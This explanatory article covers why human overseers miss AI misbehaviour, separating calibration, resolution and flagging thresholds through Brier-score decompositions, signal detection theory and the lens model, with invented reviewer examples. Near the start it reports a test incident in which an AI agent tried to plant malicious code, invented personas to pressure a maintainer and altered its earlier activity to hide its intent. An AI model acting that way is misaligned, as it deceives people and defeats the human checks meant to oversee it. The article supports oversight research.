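# Diagnosing why human overseers miss AI misbehaviour: calibration and resolution

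## What does an overseer do, and how can their judgement fail?

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 expert seminar, defines human oversight of AI as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to reduce the risks sufficiently. An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. Misbehaviour is anything the overseer is there to stop, from a wrong date in an answer to deliberate deception.

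Overseers' jobs vary. A software engineer reads a code change written by an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) and decides whether to accept it. A rater reads a chatbot's answer to a medical question and marks it sound or unsound. A recruiter reviews the applicants that a matching system has proposed for a vacancy. In each case the overseer sees an output, forms some suspicion that it is bad, and flags it or lets it through, usually without knowing at that moment whether it is bad. Letting a bad output through is called a miss, and flagging a good one is called a false alarm.

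In July 2026 a judgement of this kind stopped an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that the public does not get these models in that configuration. It also concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

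One refusal is little evidence of how good the maintainer's judgement was. A maintainer who turns away nearly every change from unknown accounts would have refused this one too, along with many honest contributions. An overseer works from cues, which are pieces of observable information that bear on whether an output is bad. The agent's edits matter because they altered those cues. Weather forecasters, who developed most of the methods for measuring judgement, did not face this problem.

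### Three faults behind the same miss

Suppose the overseer estimates the probability that an output is bad, for example at 30%. Such estimates can be flawed in two separate ways, and even when they are sound, the overseer can make a mistake in acting on them.

An overseer's probabilities may be too high or too low. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an overseer is well calibrated, 30% of the outputs she gives a 30% chance of being bad turn out to be bad. An engineer who gives a 10% chance of a fault to a kind of change that is faulty 40% of the time is poorly calibrated. Her estimates are still useful if she gives 1% to changes that are nearly always fine, because they distinguish riskier changes from safer ones.

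Or the numbers may carry no information. Resolution measures how far the share of bad outputs differs between the overseer's probability levels. If the outputs she marks 5% go wrong exactly as often as those she marks 50%, her resolution is zero. Resolution does not require the numbers to be right, as *Forecast verification*, a reference site run by meteorologists, points out. A rater who said 90% about every sound answer and 10% about every false one would have dreadful calibration and perfect resolution, and anyone who knew her habit could read her numbers upside down and catch everything. (Discrimination is the broader word for the ability to tell bad outputs from good ones, whichever measure one uses.)

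After judging how suspicious an output is, an overseer must decide whether to flag it. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which they do so, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so serious that deliberate overforecasting can make sense despite the false alarms. An overseer may correctly believe that an output has a 40% chance of being bad and still let it through, because flagging it means delay or a quarrel. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), operators sometimes leave a system's output standing because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct.

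An invented example shows how completely these faults can mask one another. A team receives 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are bad, so the base rate (the share of all outputs that are bad) is 5%. A hundred of the changes touch the login code for no stated reason, and 40 of those are bad. The other ten bad changes are among the remaining 900. The team has agreed to flag any change with at least a 20% chance of being bad. Three reviewers each check all 1,000 changes.

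| Reviewer | Suspicion of the 100 login changes | Suspicion of the other 900 | Flags at | Bad changes caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Chloe | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0 of 50 | 95% |

None of the three flags anything, so each misses all 50 bad changes, raises no false alarms and is right 950 times out of 1,000. They fail for different reasons. Ana has spotted the pattern, but her probability estimates are four times too low. Chloe's estimates are correct, but she flags a change only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be bad, and the team wanted a threshold of 20%. Ben can't tell the changes apart, so he gives each one a 5% chance of being bad. He is still perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the changes are bad.

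Ana, Ben and Chloe also need different kinds of help. Ana would flag the 100 login changes if her 10% estimate were corrected to 40%, and Chloe would flag them if her threshold were lowered to the agreed one. Either would then catch 40 bad changes and raise 60 false alarms. No such adjustment works for Ben. If his threshold were lowered to 5%, he would flag all 1,000 changes. He has to learn that login changes are more likely to be bad.

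A manager who watched only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had made Ana and Chloe worse overseers. They are now right 930 times out of 1,000, so their accuracy has dropped from 95% to 93%, but they catch 40 bad outputs where before they caught none. When bad outputs are rare, an overseer can score very high accuracy by letting everything through. *Forecast verification* gives the same warning about rare weather, where the common outcome, "no event", dominates the accuracy figure.

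Counting false alarms as well as misses reveals somewhat more. It shows, without asking for any probabilities, that someone who flags a fifth of the bad outputs and a fifth of the good ones is doing no better than chance. But Ana and Chloe would still look identical, because a belief that is too low and a threshold that is too high produce the same flags. In a made-up year of rain forecasts on the same site, the forecaster misses 23 of 105 rainy days and is right on 83% of all days. Those counts don't show whether the forecaster put the chance of rain on the 23 missed days at 5% or at 45%, so one has to ask for the probabilities.

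Some misses have nothing to do with judgement. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list power over the system as a condition for effective oversight, alongside access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so better calibration among its members would have made no difference.

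### From weather forecasts to trust in machines

The Brier score, the standard way to grade probabilities, comes from weather forecasting. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. It is named after Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness.

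A single score still lumps the faults together. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy divided it into three terms: the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts, and their resolution. The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better. None of the terms includes the threshold. Murphy later distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches events, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. A badly placed threshold reduces the forecast's value without changing its quality.

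Automation researchers adopted the same vocabulary through the study of trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of that research, Lee and See distinguish misuse of automation from disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See attribute both errors partly to trust that does not match what the machine can do.

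They define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution, which they credit to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability correspond to only small differences in trust. They also define specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions of a system and whether it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Researchers still use these definitions, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) sets them out for AI coding tools.

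Lee and See define resolution slightly differently from Murphy. Ana's stated probabilities range from 1% to 10%, while the real frequencies range from about 1% to 40%. By Lee and See's definition, this looks like poor resolution, because her judgements vary much less than the real frequencies do. By Murphy's, her resolution is exactly as good as Chloe's and her only problem is calibration. Murphy's definition is better for diagnosing overseers because it separates the errors that recalibration can fix from those it can't. (Recalibration means replacing each stated probability with the frequency it corresponds to in past data.) It also applies to single outputs, which overseers have to judge, whereas Lee and See were mostly concerned with trust in a system. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses Murphy's split, scoring each participant's judgements separately for reliability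 and resolution.

An older result in Lee and See's review is a reason not to attribute every miss to too much trust. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire meant to measure complacency about automation, then had them watch for automation failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of the failures, and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See call this unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. This is only one experiment, but it fits the distinction between a person's general level of trust and their ability to spot a failure.

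### Automation bias and the law

When overseers misjudge a machine's output, the problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on that output. The EDPS describes it as accepting an output as valid primarily because an automated system produced it. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody, and they frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation.

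As a diagnosis the term is too coarse, since any of the three faults could produce that pattern. An officer might think the algorithm more accurate than it is, and so suspect its errors too little. Another might have stopped reading the files, and have no basis for suspecting one recommendation more than another. A third might see that a recommendation was wrong and judge that overruling it was not worth the trouble. (Officers who followed good advice because it was good would also look much the same from outside.)

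EU law nonetheless addresses automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and halt the system. This duty does not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to the Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

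Awareness is an odd requirement. It might raise an overseer's suspicions, or lower the threshold for acting on them, but it would give Ben no new way to tell one code change from another. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Compliance is also hard to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine an auditor ticking a box to confirm that the overseer "has been made aware" of overtrust, and warn that an organisation could pass such a checklist even if its oversight did not work. As an alternative, they describe watching overseers at work to see whether they detect bad outputs, which is more convincing but much more expensive.

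### The inference from fault to remedy

Separating the two faults suggests training overseers whose calibration is poor and building better tools for those whose resolution is poor. This makes some sense. Ana already has the information and only has to learn what actual frequency her 10% corresponds to, which looking at her own record might teach her. Ben lacks that information, so coaching him about confidence would not help, but a display that marked every change to the login code might greatly improve his results.

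But both halves of this rule can fail. Ben may miss the pattern because his screen doesn't show which files a change touches, or because nobody taught him that login changes are dangerous. In the second case, a lesson would help him more than a new screen. Ana may not need training, because anyone with a record of her past judgements could read 40% wherever she writes 10%. And the rule doesn't help Chloe, whose beliefs were right and who only needed to be told where the team had set the threshold.

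## How is a judgement score split into calibration and resolution?

To calculate a Brier score, take the probability p that an overseer gave to each output being bad, and the outcome y. If she said 30% and the output was bad (y = 1), the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. If it was good (y = 0), the error is 0.3² = 0.09. Averaging over all N outputs gives

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

It runs from 0, for someone who is always certain and always right, to 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own version ran from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure used here.)

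Squaring has a purpose. Suppose outputs of some kind are bad with frequency f, and the overseer gives all of them the same probability p. A share f of them costs her (1 − p)² each and the rest cost her p² each, so her average is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is zero only when p equals f, so she gets her best score by stating the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that absolute error lacks this property because it favours extreme answers. If 10% of the outputs are bad, saying 0% every time gives the smallest average absolute error. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself" when errors are squared.

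Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad (a base rate of 10%). Each reviewer flags any output they think is at least 50% likely to be bad.

| | Lower suspicion | Higher suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1% on 850 outputs (10 bad) | 30% on 150 outputs (90 bad) |
| Reviewer B | 8% on 500 outputs (40 bad) | 12% on 500 outputs (60 bad) |

Neither reviewer ever gives an output at least a 50% chance of being bad, so both miss all 100 bad outputs and raise no false alarms. But their Brier scores differ, at 0.0594 for A and 0.0896 for B.

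### Deriving the three terms

Murphy's identity is: Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty. His 1973 derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one, which also makes it plainer what the terms mean. It compares three sets of probabilities for the same outputs:

- the stated probabilities, with Brier score S
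- the recalibrated probabilities, where the observed frequency replaces each stated value (for A, 60% replaces 30%), with Brier score R
- the base rate, here 10%, for every output, with Brier score C

Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

S = (S − R) − (C − R) + C

This is true of any three numbers. What needs showing is that the pieces are Murphy's terms, and the equation for the average squared error does that almost at once. Consider the nₖ outputs to which the reviewer gave probability pₖ, and let fₖ be the share of them that were bad. On these outputs the stated probability scores (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), the recalibrated one scores fₖ(1 − fₖ), and the base rate b scores (b − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). The common part cancels in each subtraction. Averaging over all probability levels leaves

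Calibration error = S − R = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

Resolution = C − R = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = C = b(1 − b)

Calibration error is how much the score would improve if the judgements were recalibrated, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated judgements would score than those of a person who knows only the base rate.

Nearly all of Reviewer A's calibration error comes from the outputs she marked 30%, which contribute 0.15 × (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.0135. Her resolution is 0.85 × (0.012 − 0.10)² + 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.10)² = 0.0441. Reviewer B has no calibration error, since his 8% and 12% estimates match the observed rates, and his resolution is 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.10)² + 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004.

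| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of stated probabilities | 0.0594 | 0.0896 |
| Score of recalibrated probabilities | 0.0459 | 0.0896 |
| Score of the base rate | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Calibration error | 0.0135 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0441 | 0.0004 |

A reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability, shows the same thing. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A's point for 30% is at a height of 60%, far above the diagonal, and *Forecast verification* calls this underforecasting. Both of B's points lie on the diagonal, but very close to the horizontal line at 10%. Calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance from that horizontal line.

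Uncertainty depends only on the outputs, and ignoring it leads to bad comparisons. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first has the better raw score but did worse than the base rate would have. Only 10% of that diagnostician's patients had the disease, so quoting the base rate to everyone would have scored 0.09, which is better by 0.04. The second diagnostician saw patients of whom 45% had the disease, where the base rate alone scores 0.2475, and so improved on it by 0.0175. Ranking overseers by raw Brier score is the same mistake when some of them review riskier work.

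### What recalibration can repair

Replacing Reviewer A's 30% estimates with 60% puts 150 outputs over the 50% threshold. She then catches 90 of the 100 bad outputs but also raises 60 false alarms. The same procedure leaves Reviewer B's estimates of 8% and 12% unchanged, so he still misses every bad output.

No adjustment of B's numbers would add to his resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that a forecast computed from another forecast can't have higher resolution than the original. A rule that receives only the number 12% has to treat all 500 outputs with that number alike. It can merge B's two groups, but it can't find the 60 bad outputs inside one of them. In machine learning, *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the same idea to define calibration error as the part of the loss that the best possible post-processing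 removes, and "refinement error" as what remains. A's refinement error is 0.0459, the score of her recalibrated probabilities.

The total score can therefore favour the less useful reviewer. If A had said 5% instead of 30% about her 150 suspicious outputs, her Brier score would have been 0.0913, worse than both B's score and the score from quoting the base rate. Her resolution would still have been 0.0441, about a hundred times B's. She would have been the better reviewer to keep, provided someone corrected her stated probabilities.

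A large calibration error doesn't guarantee that translating the numbers will help, either. Suppose a reviewer says 50% about every output because he has no idea which ones are bad. His score is 0.25 and his calibration error is 0.16, about twelve times A's. Recalibration cuts his score to 0.09, but he goes from flagging all 1,000 outputs to flagging none, and his judgements can't distinguish bad outputs from good ones before or after. People do sometimes answer this way. In Yates's forecasting study, they tended to say 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. Calibration error measures how much recalibration would improve the score, but whether it would also make an overseer better at catching bad outputs depends on the overseer's resolution.

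Two practical conditions apply to A's rescue. The 60% came from the same 1,000 outputs that it then corrected, whereas a real team would have to learn it from past cases and apply it to new ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, warn that fitting the correction on the data that produced the predictions makes calibration look too good. The split also depends somewhat on the method of recalibration. Siegert analysed 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last. When he recalibrated by sorting the forecasts into five bins, calibration error came to 0.022 and resolution to 0.125. When he fitted a smooth curve instead, they came to 0.010 and 0.113. The forecasts were the same, and only the idea of what counts as a correctable error had changed. (With few cases the estimates are also biased.)

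Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same three terms, with another measure of distance in place of the squared difference. The main alternative to squared error is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened. On that score, Reviewer A has a calibration error of 0.029, a resolution of 0.170 and an uncertainty of 0.325, for a total of 0.184. Reviewer B's calibration error is again zero and his resolution is 0.002. The diagnosis is unchanged, although the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes far more heavily. A reviewer who says 0% about an output that proves bad gets an infinite penalty.

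In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) extends the split beyond probabilities to forecasts of averages and other quantities. He interprets resolution as information content and miscalibration as systematic mistakes. He applied the split to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose predictions of growth and inflation are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. He found no sign of miscalibration, so the economists weren't making an error that someone could correct from their record. He traced the drop to resolution, meaning that they had little information about the next quarter.

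### Shifted and over-extreme probabilities

Calibration error is a single number, and quite different habits can produce it. One person rates everything too safe. Another is too sure in both directions, calling risky outputs almost certainly bad and safer ones almost certainly fine. A standard way of telling them apart uses log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the linear-in-log-odds model:

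corrected log-odds = slope × stated log-odds + intercept

The intercept moves all the probabilities up or down together, and the slope spreads them out or pulls them closer together. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the probabilities need no correction. Fitting the line is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose three kinds of output are bad 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and two reviewers estimate these probabilities. The first is too extreme and doubles the true log-odds. The second shifts every estimate towards "safe" by stating a quarter of the true odds that an output is bad.

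| True frequency | Over-extreme reviewer says | Shifted reviewer says |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% |
| Correction needed | slope 0.5, intercept 0 | slope 1, intercept 1.39 |

If both reviewers flag at 50%, the over-extreme reviewer flags exactly what a perfectly calibrated one would, because her distortion disappears at 50%. The shifted reviewer lets through every output in the middle row. If they flag at 5%, which is suitable where misses are very harmful, both wrongly pass the outputs in the top row. Telling the over-extreme reviewer to be less sure of herself would help her, but it would do little for the shifted reviewer, who has to become more suspicious of every output.

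For Reviewer A, the line has a slope of about 1.3 and an intercept of about 1.5. Her main error is that her probabilities are shifted towards safe, but she also separates her two groups slightly too little. A straight line fits her judgements perfectly because she uses only two probability levels. It would not fit most real people's judgements perfectly.

The slope is easy to misread because a value below 1 has opposite meanings in different versions of the model. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* contains a version, credited to Zhang and Maloney, that converts true probabilities to stated ones. In that version, a slope below 1 means that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which is a common finding. Guthrie and Franck's version converts stated probabilities to corrected ones, so a slope below 1 means that the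 stated probabilities were too extreme.

Guthrie and Franck also separate resolution from boldness, which they define as the spread of the stated probabilities, regardless of what happened. A reviewer who assigned 5% and 95% to outputs at random would be very bold but have no resolution. For a set of well-informed predictions of home wins in ice hockey, they found that accepting a 95% instead of a 99% probability of being calibrated widened the range of predicted probabilities from 26–78% to 10–91%.

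### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates divided the Brier score differently. He wanted components that describe what the judge does, and his version needs no sorting into probability levels:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + variance of the stated probabilities + (average stated probability − b)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much stated probabilities rise when the output is bad. It equals the gap between the average probability given to bad outputs and the average given to good ones, multiplied by b(1 − b). Reviewer A gives bad outputs 27.1% on average and good ones 2.9%, while Reviewer B's averages are 10.4% and just under 10.0%. Yates considered this covariance central to forecasting skill and thought researchers were paying too much attention to calibration.

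The squared term measures overall bias. A's average suspicion is 5.4%, about half the actual 10% rate of bad outputs, yet the term is only 0.0022. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that this component is often close to zero because it squares a difference between averages. The signed difference is more informative.

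Yates also split the variance into the minimum needed to produce the observed gap and an excess, which he interpreted as a response to things unrelated to the event. About half of A's variance is excess, compared with nearly all of B's.

Murphy's split is better for deciding whether recalibration would help. Recalibrating A doubles her covariance, from 0.0218 to 0.0441, but leaves her resolution unchanged, because she has learned nothing new. Yates fairly objected that resolution and calibration error are algebraically linked. If A learned to pick out a group of outputs that were bad more than 60% of the time, but kept rating them 30% likely to be bad, both her resolution and her calibration error would rise. A reviewer who has become more perceptive can therefore look worse calibrated until she adjusts her probabilities.

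### d-prime and the criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction but doesn't require people to state probabilities. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a person who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Days that turn out wet tend to look worse than days that stay dry, but some look the same. The theory represents wet and dry days as two overlapping bell curves along a scale of evidence. The person picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and drives whenever the sky looks worse than that.

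Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, an observer for whom the curves overlap completely is entirely insensitive to the difference. In the simple version, where both curves have the same width, two rates are enough to calculate it:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

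The hit rate is the share of bad outputs the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs she flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 1.28). *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* gives the matching formula for the criterion, −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A high value means the overseer is reluctant to flag.

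At the thresholds Reviewers A and B actually use, d-prime is undefined, because their hit and false-alarm rates are both zero and z of zero is minus infinity. But because they stated probabilities, we can calculate what would happen at a lower threshold. If A flagged everything she marked 30%, her hit rate would be 90% and her false-alarm rate would be 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. Her d-prime would be 1.28 + 1.50, or about 2.8. If B flagged everything he marked 12%, his hit rate would be 60% and his false-alarm rate 49%, for a d-prime of about 0.3. Their criteria at those thresholds would be 0.11 and −0.11, both close to neutral.

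The ROC curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher suspicion than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The area is 0.92 for A and 0.56 for B, and guessing would give 0.5. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that recalibration leaves the curve unchanged, apart from ties, as long as it never reverses the judge's ranking of any two outputs.

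D-prime, ROC area and resolution all measure discrimination, but they are not interchangeable. Resolution ignores direction, so a rater who always gives good outputs a higher probability of being bad than bad outputs can have full resolution and a ROC area of zero. Resolution also depends on the base rate. If bad outputs fell from 10% of the total to 1%, and A still picked out 90% of the bad outputs and 6.7% of the good ones, her d-prime would still be 2.8. But only 12% of the outputs she picked out would be bad, compared with 60% before, and her resolution would fall from half of the maximum possible to a tenth. Her old correction from 30% to 60% would also be badly wrong.

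### Why a calibrated overseer can still miss

Signal detection theory uses only reviewers' flags, so it can't distinguish a reviewer whose probabilities are too low from one who demands too much evidence before flagging. Reviewer A could keep her miscalibrated probabilities, start flagging at 30%, and catch the same 90 bad outputs that she would have caught after recalibration.

Stated probabilities do separate the two faults. A reviewer who gave A's two groups their true frequencies, 1.2% and 60%, but flagged only outputs she rated 70% or higher would have the same fault as Chloe. This reviewer would miss all 100 bad outputs, yet her calibration error would be zero and her Brier score would be 0.0459, which is better than A's.

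The right threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bad output exceeds 1 in 10. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) give a medical example in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. A doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5% risk is in effect judging a missed disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A and B were using a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if both errors are equally bad, an odd assumption for most oversight.

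With calibrated probabilities, the threshold depends only on this ratio, because the probability already includes the base rate. In signal detection theory, the criterion is set on a scale of raw evidence, so the best criterion also depends on the base rate. Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adjust their criterion when experimenters change the payoffs, so an overseer may need to be told the threshold as a number. In medicine, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patients.

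### Equal resolution, unequal use

Reviewer B's resolution of 0.0004 has some value at a threshold of 10%, though it had none at 50%. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, flagging nothing and flagging everything both give a total penalty of 900. B flags the outputs he marked 12%, which catches 60 cases of misbehaviour and raises 440 false alarms, for a penalty of 800. Reviewer A's penalty would be 150.

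How useful a reviewer's resolution is depends on where it falls on the probability scale. Suppose two more invented reviewers, C and D, judge the same 1,000 outputs. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of exactly 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.08. C is good at recognising a few very suspicious outputs. He gives 20 outputs an 80% probability of being bad, and 16 of them are, while he gives the rest 8.6%. D is good at clearing outputs. She gives 0% to 500 outputs, none of which are bad, and 20% to the other 500, which include all 100 bad ones.

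| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging at 50% | catches 16, 4 false alarms | catches 0, no false alarms |
| Flagging at 10% | catches 16, 4 false alarms | catches 100, 400 false alarms |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, C is the better reviewer, with 88 errors to D's 100. If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, D is better, with a weighted error total of 400 to C's 760. A measure of their discrimination that ignores the threshold therefore can't show which of them to employ.

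Assel and colleagues argue against using the Brier score to choose medical tests. They compare a test that detects 95% of disease but clears only 50% of healthy patients with one that detects 50% and clears 95%. Both have a ROC area of 0.725. When a fifth of patients have the disease, the second test has the better Brier score, even if each result is converted into the correct probability. But if the disease is fatal when missed and easily treated when found, a doctor would want the first. They recommend net benefit instead, which is the share of all patients whom the test correctly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags multiplied by the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, those odds are 1/19, and the first test scores 0.169 while the second scores 0.098.

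The direction of a calibration error matters for the same reason. In another of their comparisons, a model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). When misses do more harm than false alarms, an overseer who is too suspicious does less harm than one who is not suspicious enough, but squaring the calibration error hides which of the two an overseer is.

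Net benefit is the better guide to whose judgements to rely on at a given threshold. It is no use for diagnosis, because it depends only on what the reviewer flags. At a 50% threshold, for example, Reviewers A and B both have a net benefit of zero.

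## When an overseer cannot tell good from bad, where does the fault lie?

Reviewer B's resolution of 0.0004 means that he could barely tell bad outputs from good ones, but we can't infer the cause from it. His screen may have hidden the difference, as Ben's did, or nobody may have taught him that it mattered. He may also have known what to look for but only sometimes remembered to look. Or the bad outputs may have matched the good ones in every recorded respect, in which case neither a better display nor training would help.

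### Outcome, cues and judge

Psychologists separate such causes with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed for research on visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* (2025) that the judge can't observe the outcome directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's illness, and has to infer it from cues. The cues act like a lens between the judge and the outcome. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it correlates with the outcome, and a degree of use, which is how strongly it correlates with the judgement. A good judge relies most on the cues with the highest validity.

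Kenneth Hammond applied the model to professionals in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. The correlation could have been this low because the inkblot responses contained little information about IQ or because the psychologists used them badly. To distinguish these explanations, Hammond also measured how each feature correlated with IQ and with the psychologists' estimates.

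The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, puts these measurements together. It needs two regression formulas based on the same cues. One predicts the outcome as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's answers. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, a report for a US naval training centre, give the equation in this form (with simpler symbols here):

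r = G × Rₒ × Rⱼ + C × √(1 − Rₒ²) × √(1 − Rⱼ²)

- r is the correlation between judgement and outcome.
- Rₒ is the correlation between the outcome and the formula that predicts it, so it measures how much the cues reveal.
- Rⱼ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the formula that predicts them, so it measures how consistently the judge uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures whether the judge weights the cues as the outcome requires.
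- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors.

Researchers usually find that the term containing C is very small, and many drop it. Then r is G × Rₒ × Rⱼ, so a judge who does badly must be low on at least one of the three.

### Seven components

Correlation ignores whether the judge's numbers are at the right level. Kirlik and Strauss plot two sets of distance estimates for the same approaching aircraft, one averaging 11 miles and the other 80, and both correlate perfectly with the true distances. Murphy (1988) dealt with this by splitting a skill score, which is the share of the base rate's Brier score that a judge eliminates:

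Skill = 1 − (judge's Brier score ÷ base rate's Brier score)

Skill = r² − (r − sⱼ/sₒ)² − ((average stated probability − b)/sₒ)²

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of the stated probabilities, sₒ is that of the outcomes (coded 0 or 1), and b is the base rate. The first subtraction is conditional bias, a penalty for probabilities that vary too much or too little. It is zero when sⱼ equals r × sₒ, so someone who knows little should keep all her estimates close to the base rate. The second subtraction is unconditional bias, a penalty for being too suspicious or too trusting on average.

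Reviewer A, who marked 850 outputs 1% and 150 outputs 30%, has a correlation of 0.70. Her skill is 0.49 − 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.34. The 0.49 is her resolution divided by the uncertainty, and the two biases add up to her calibration error divided by the uncertainty. These matches are exact for her because she uses only two probability levels. With more levels, r² can understate resolution, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships.

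Thomas Stewart substituted the lens model's three factors for r in 1990. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, then split two of those factors again, which gives

r = environmental predictability × fidelity of the information system × match × reliability of information acquisition × reliability of information processing

The two biases bring the number of components to seven. ("Reliability" here means consistency, whereas meteorologists use it for calibration error.) Stewart and Lusk were writing about forecasters, and used the components to review research and discuss how to improve forecasts. When someone reviews an AI agent's code changes, problems in different components may need quite different repairs.

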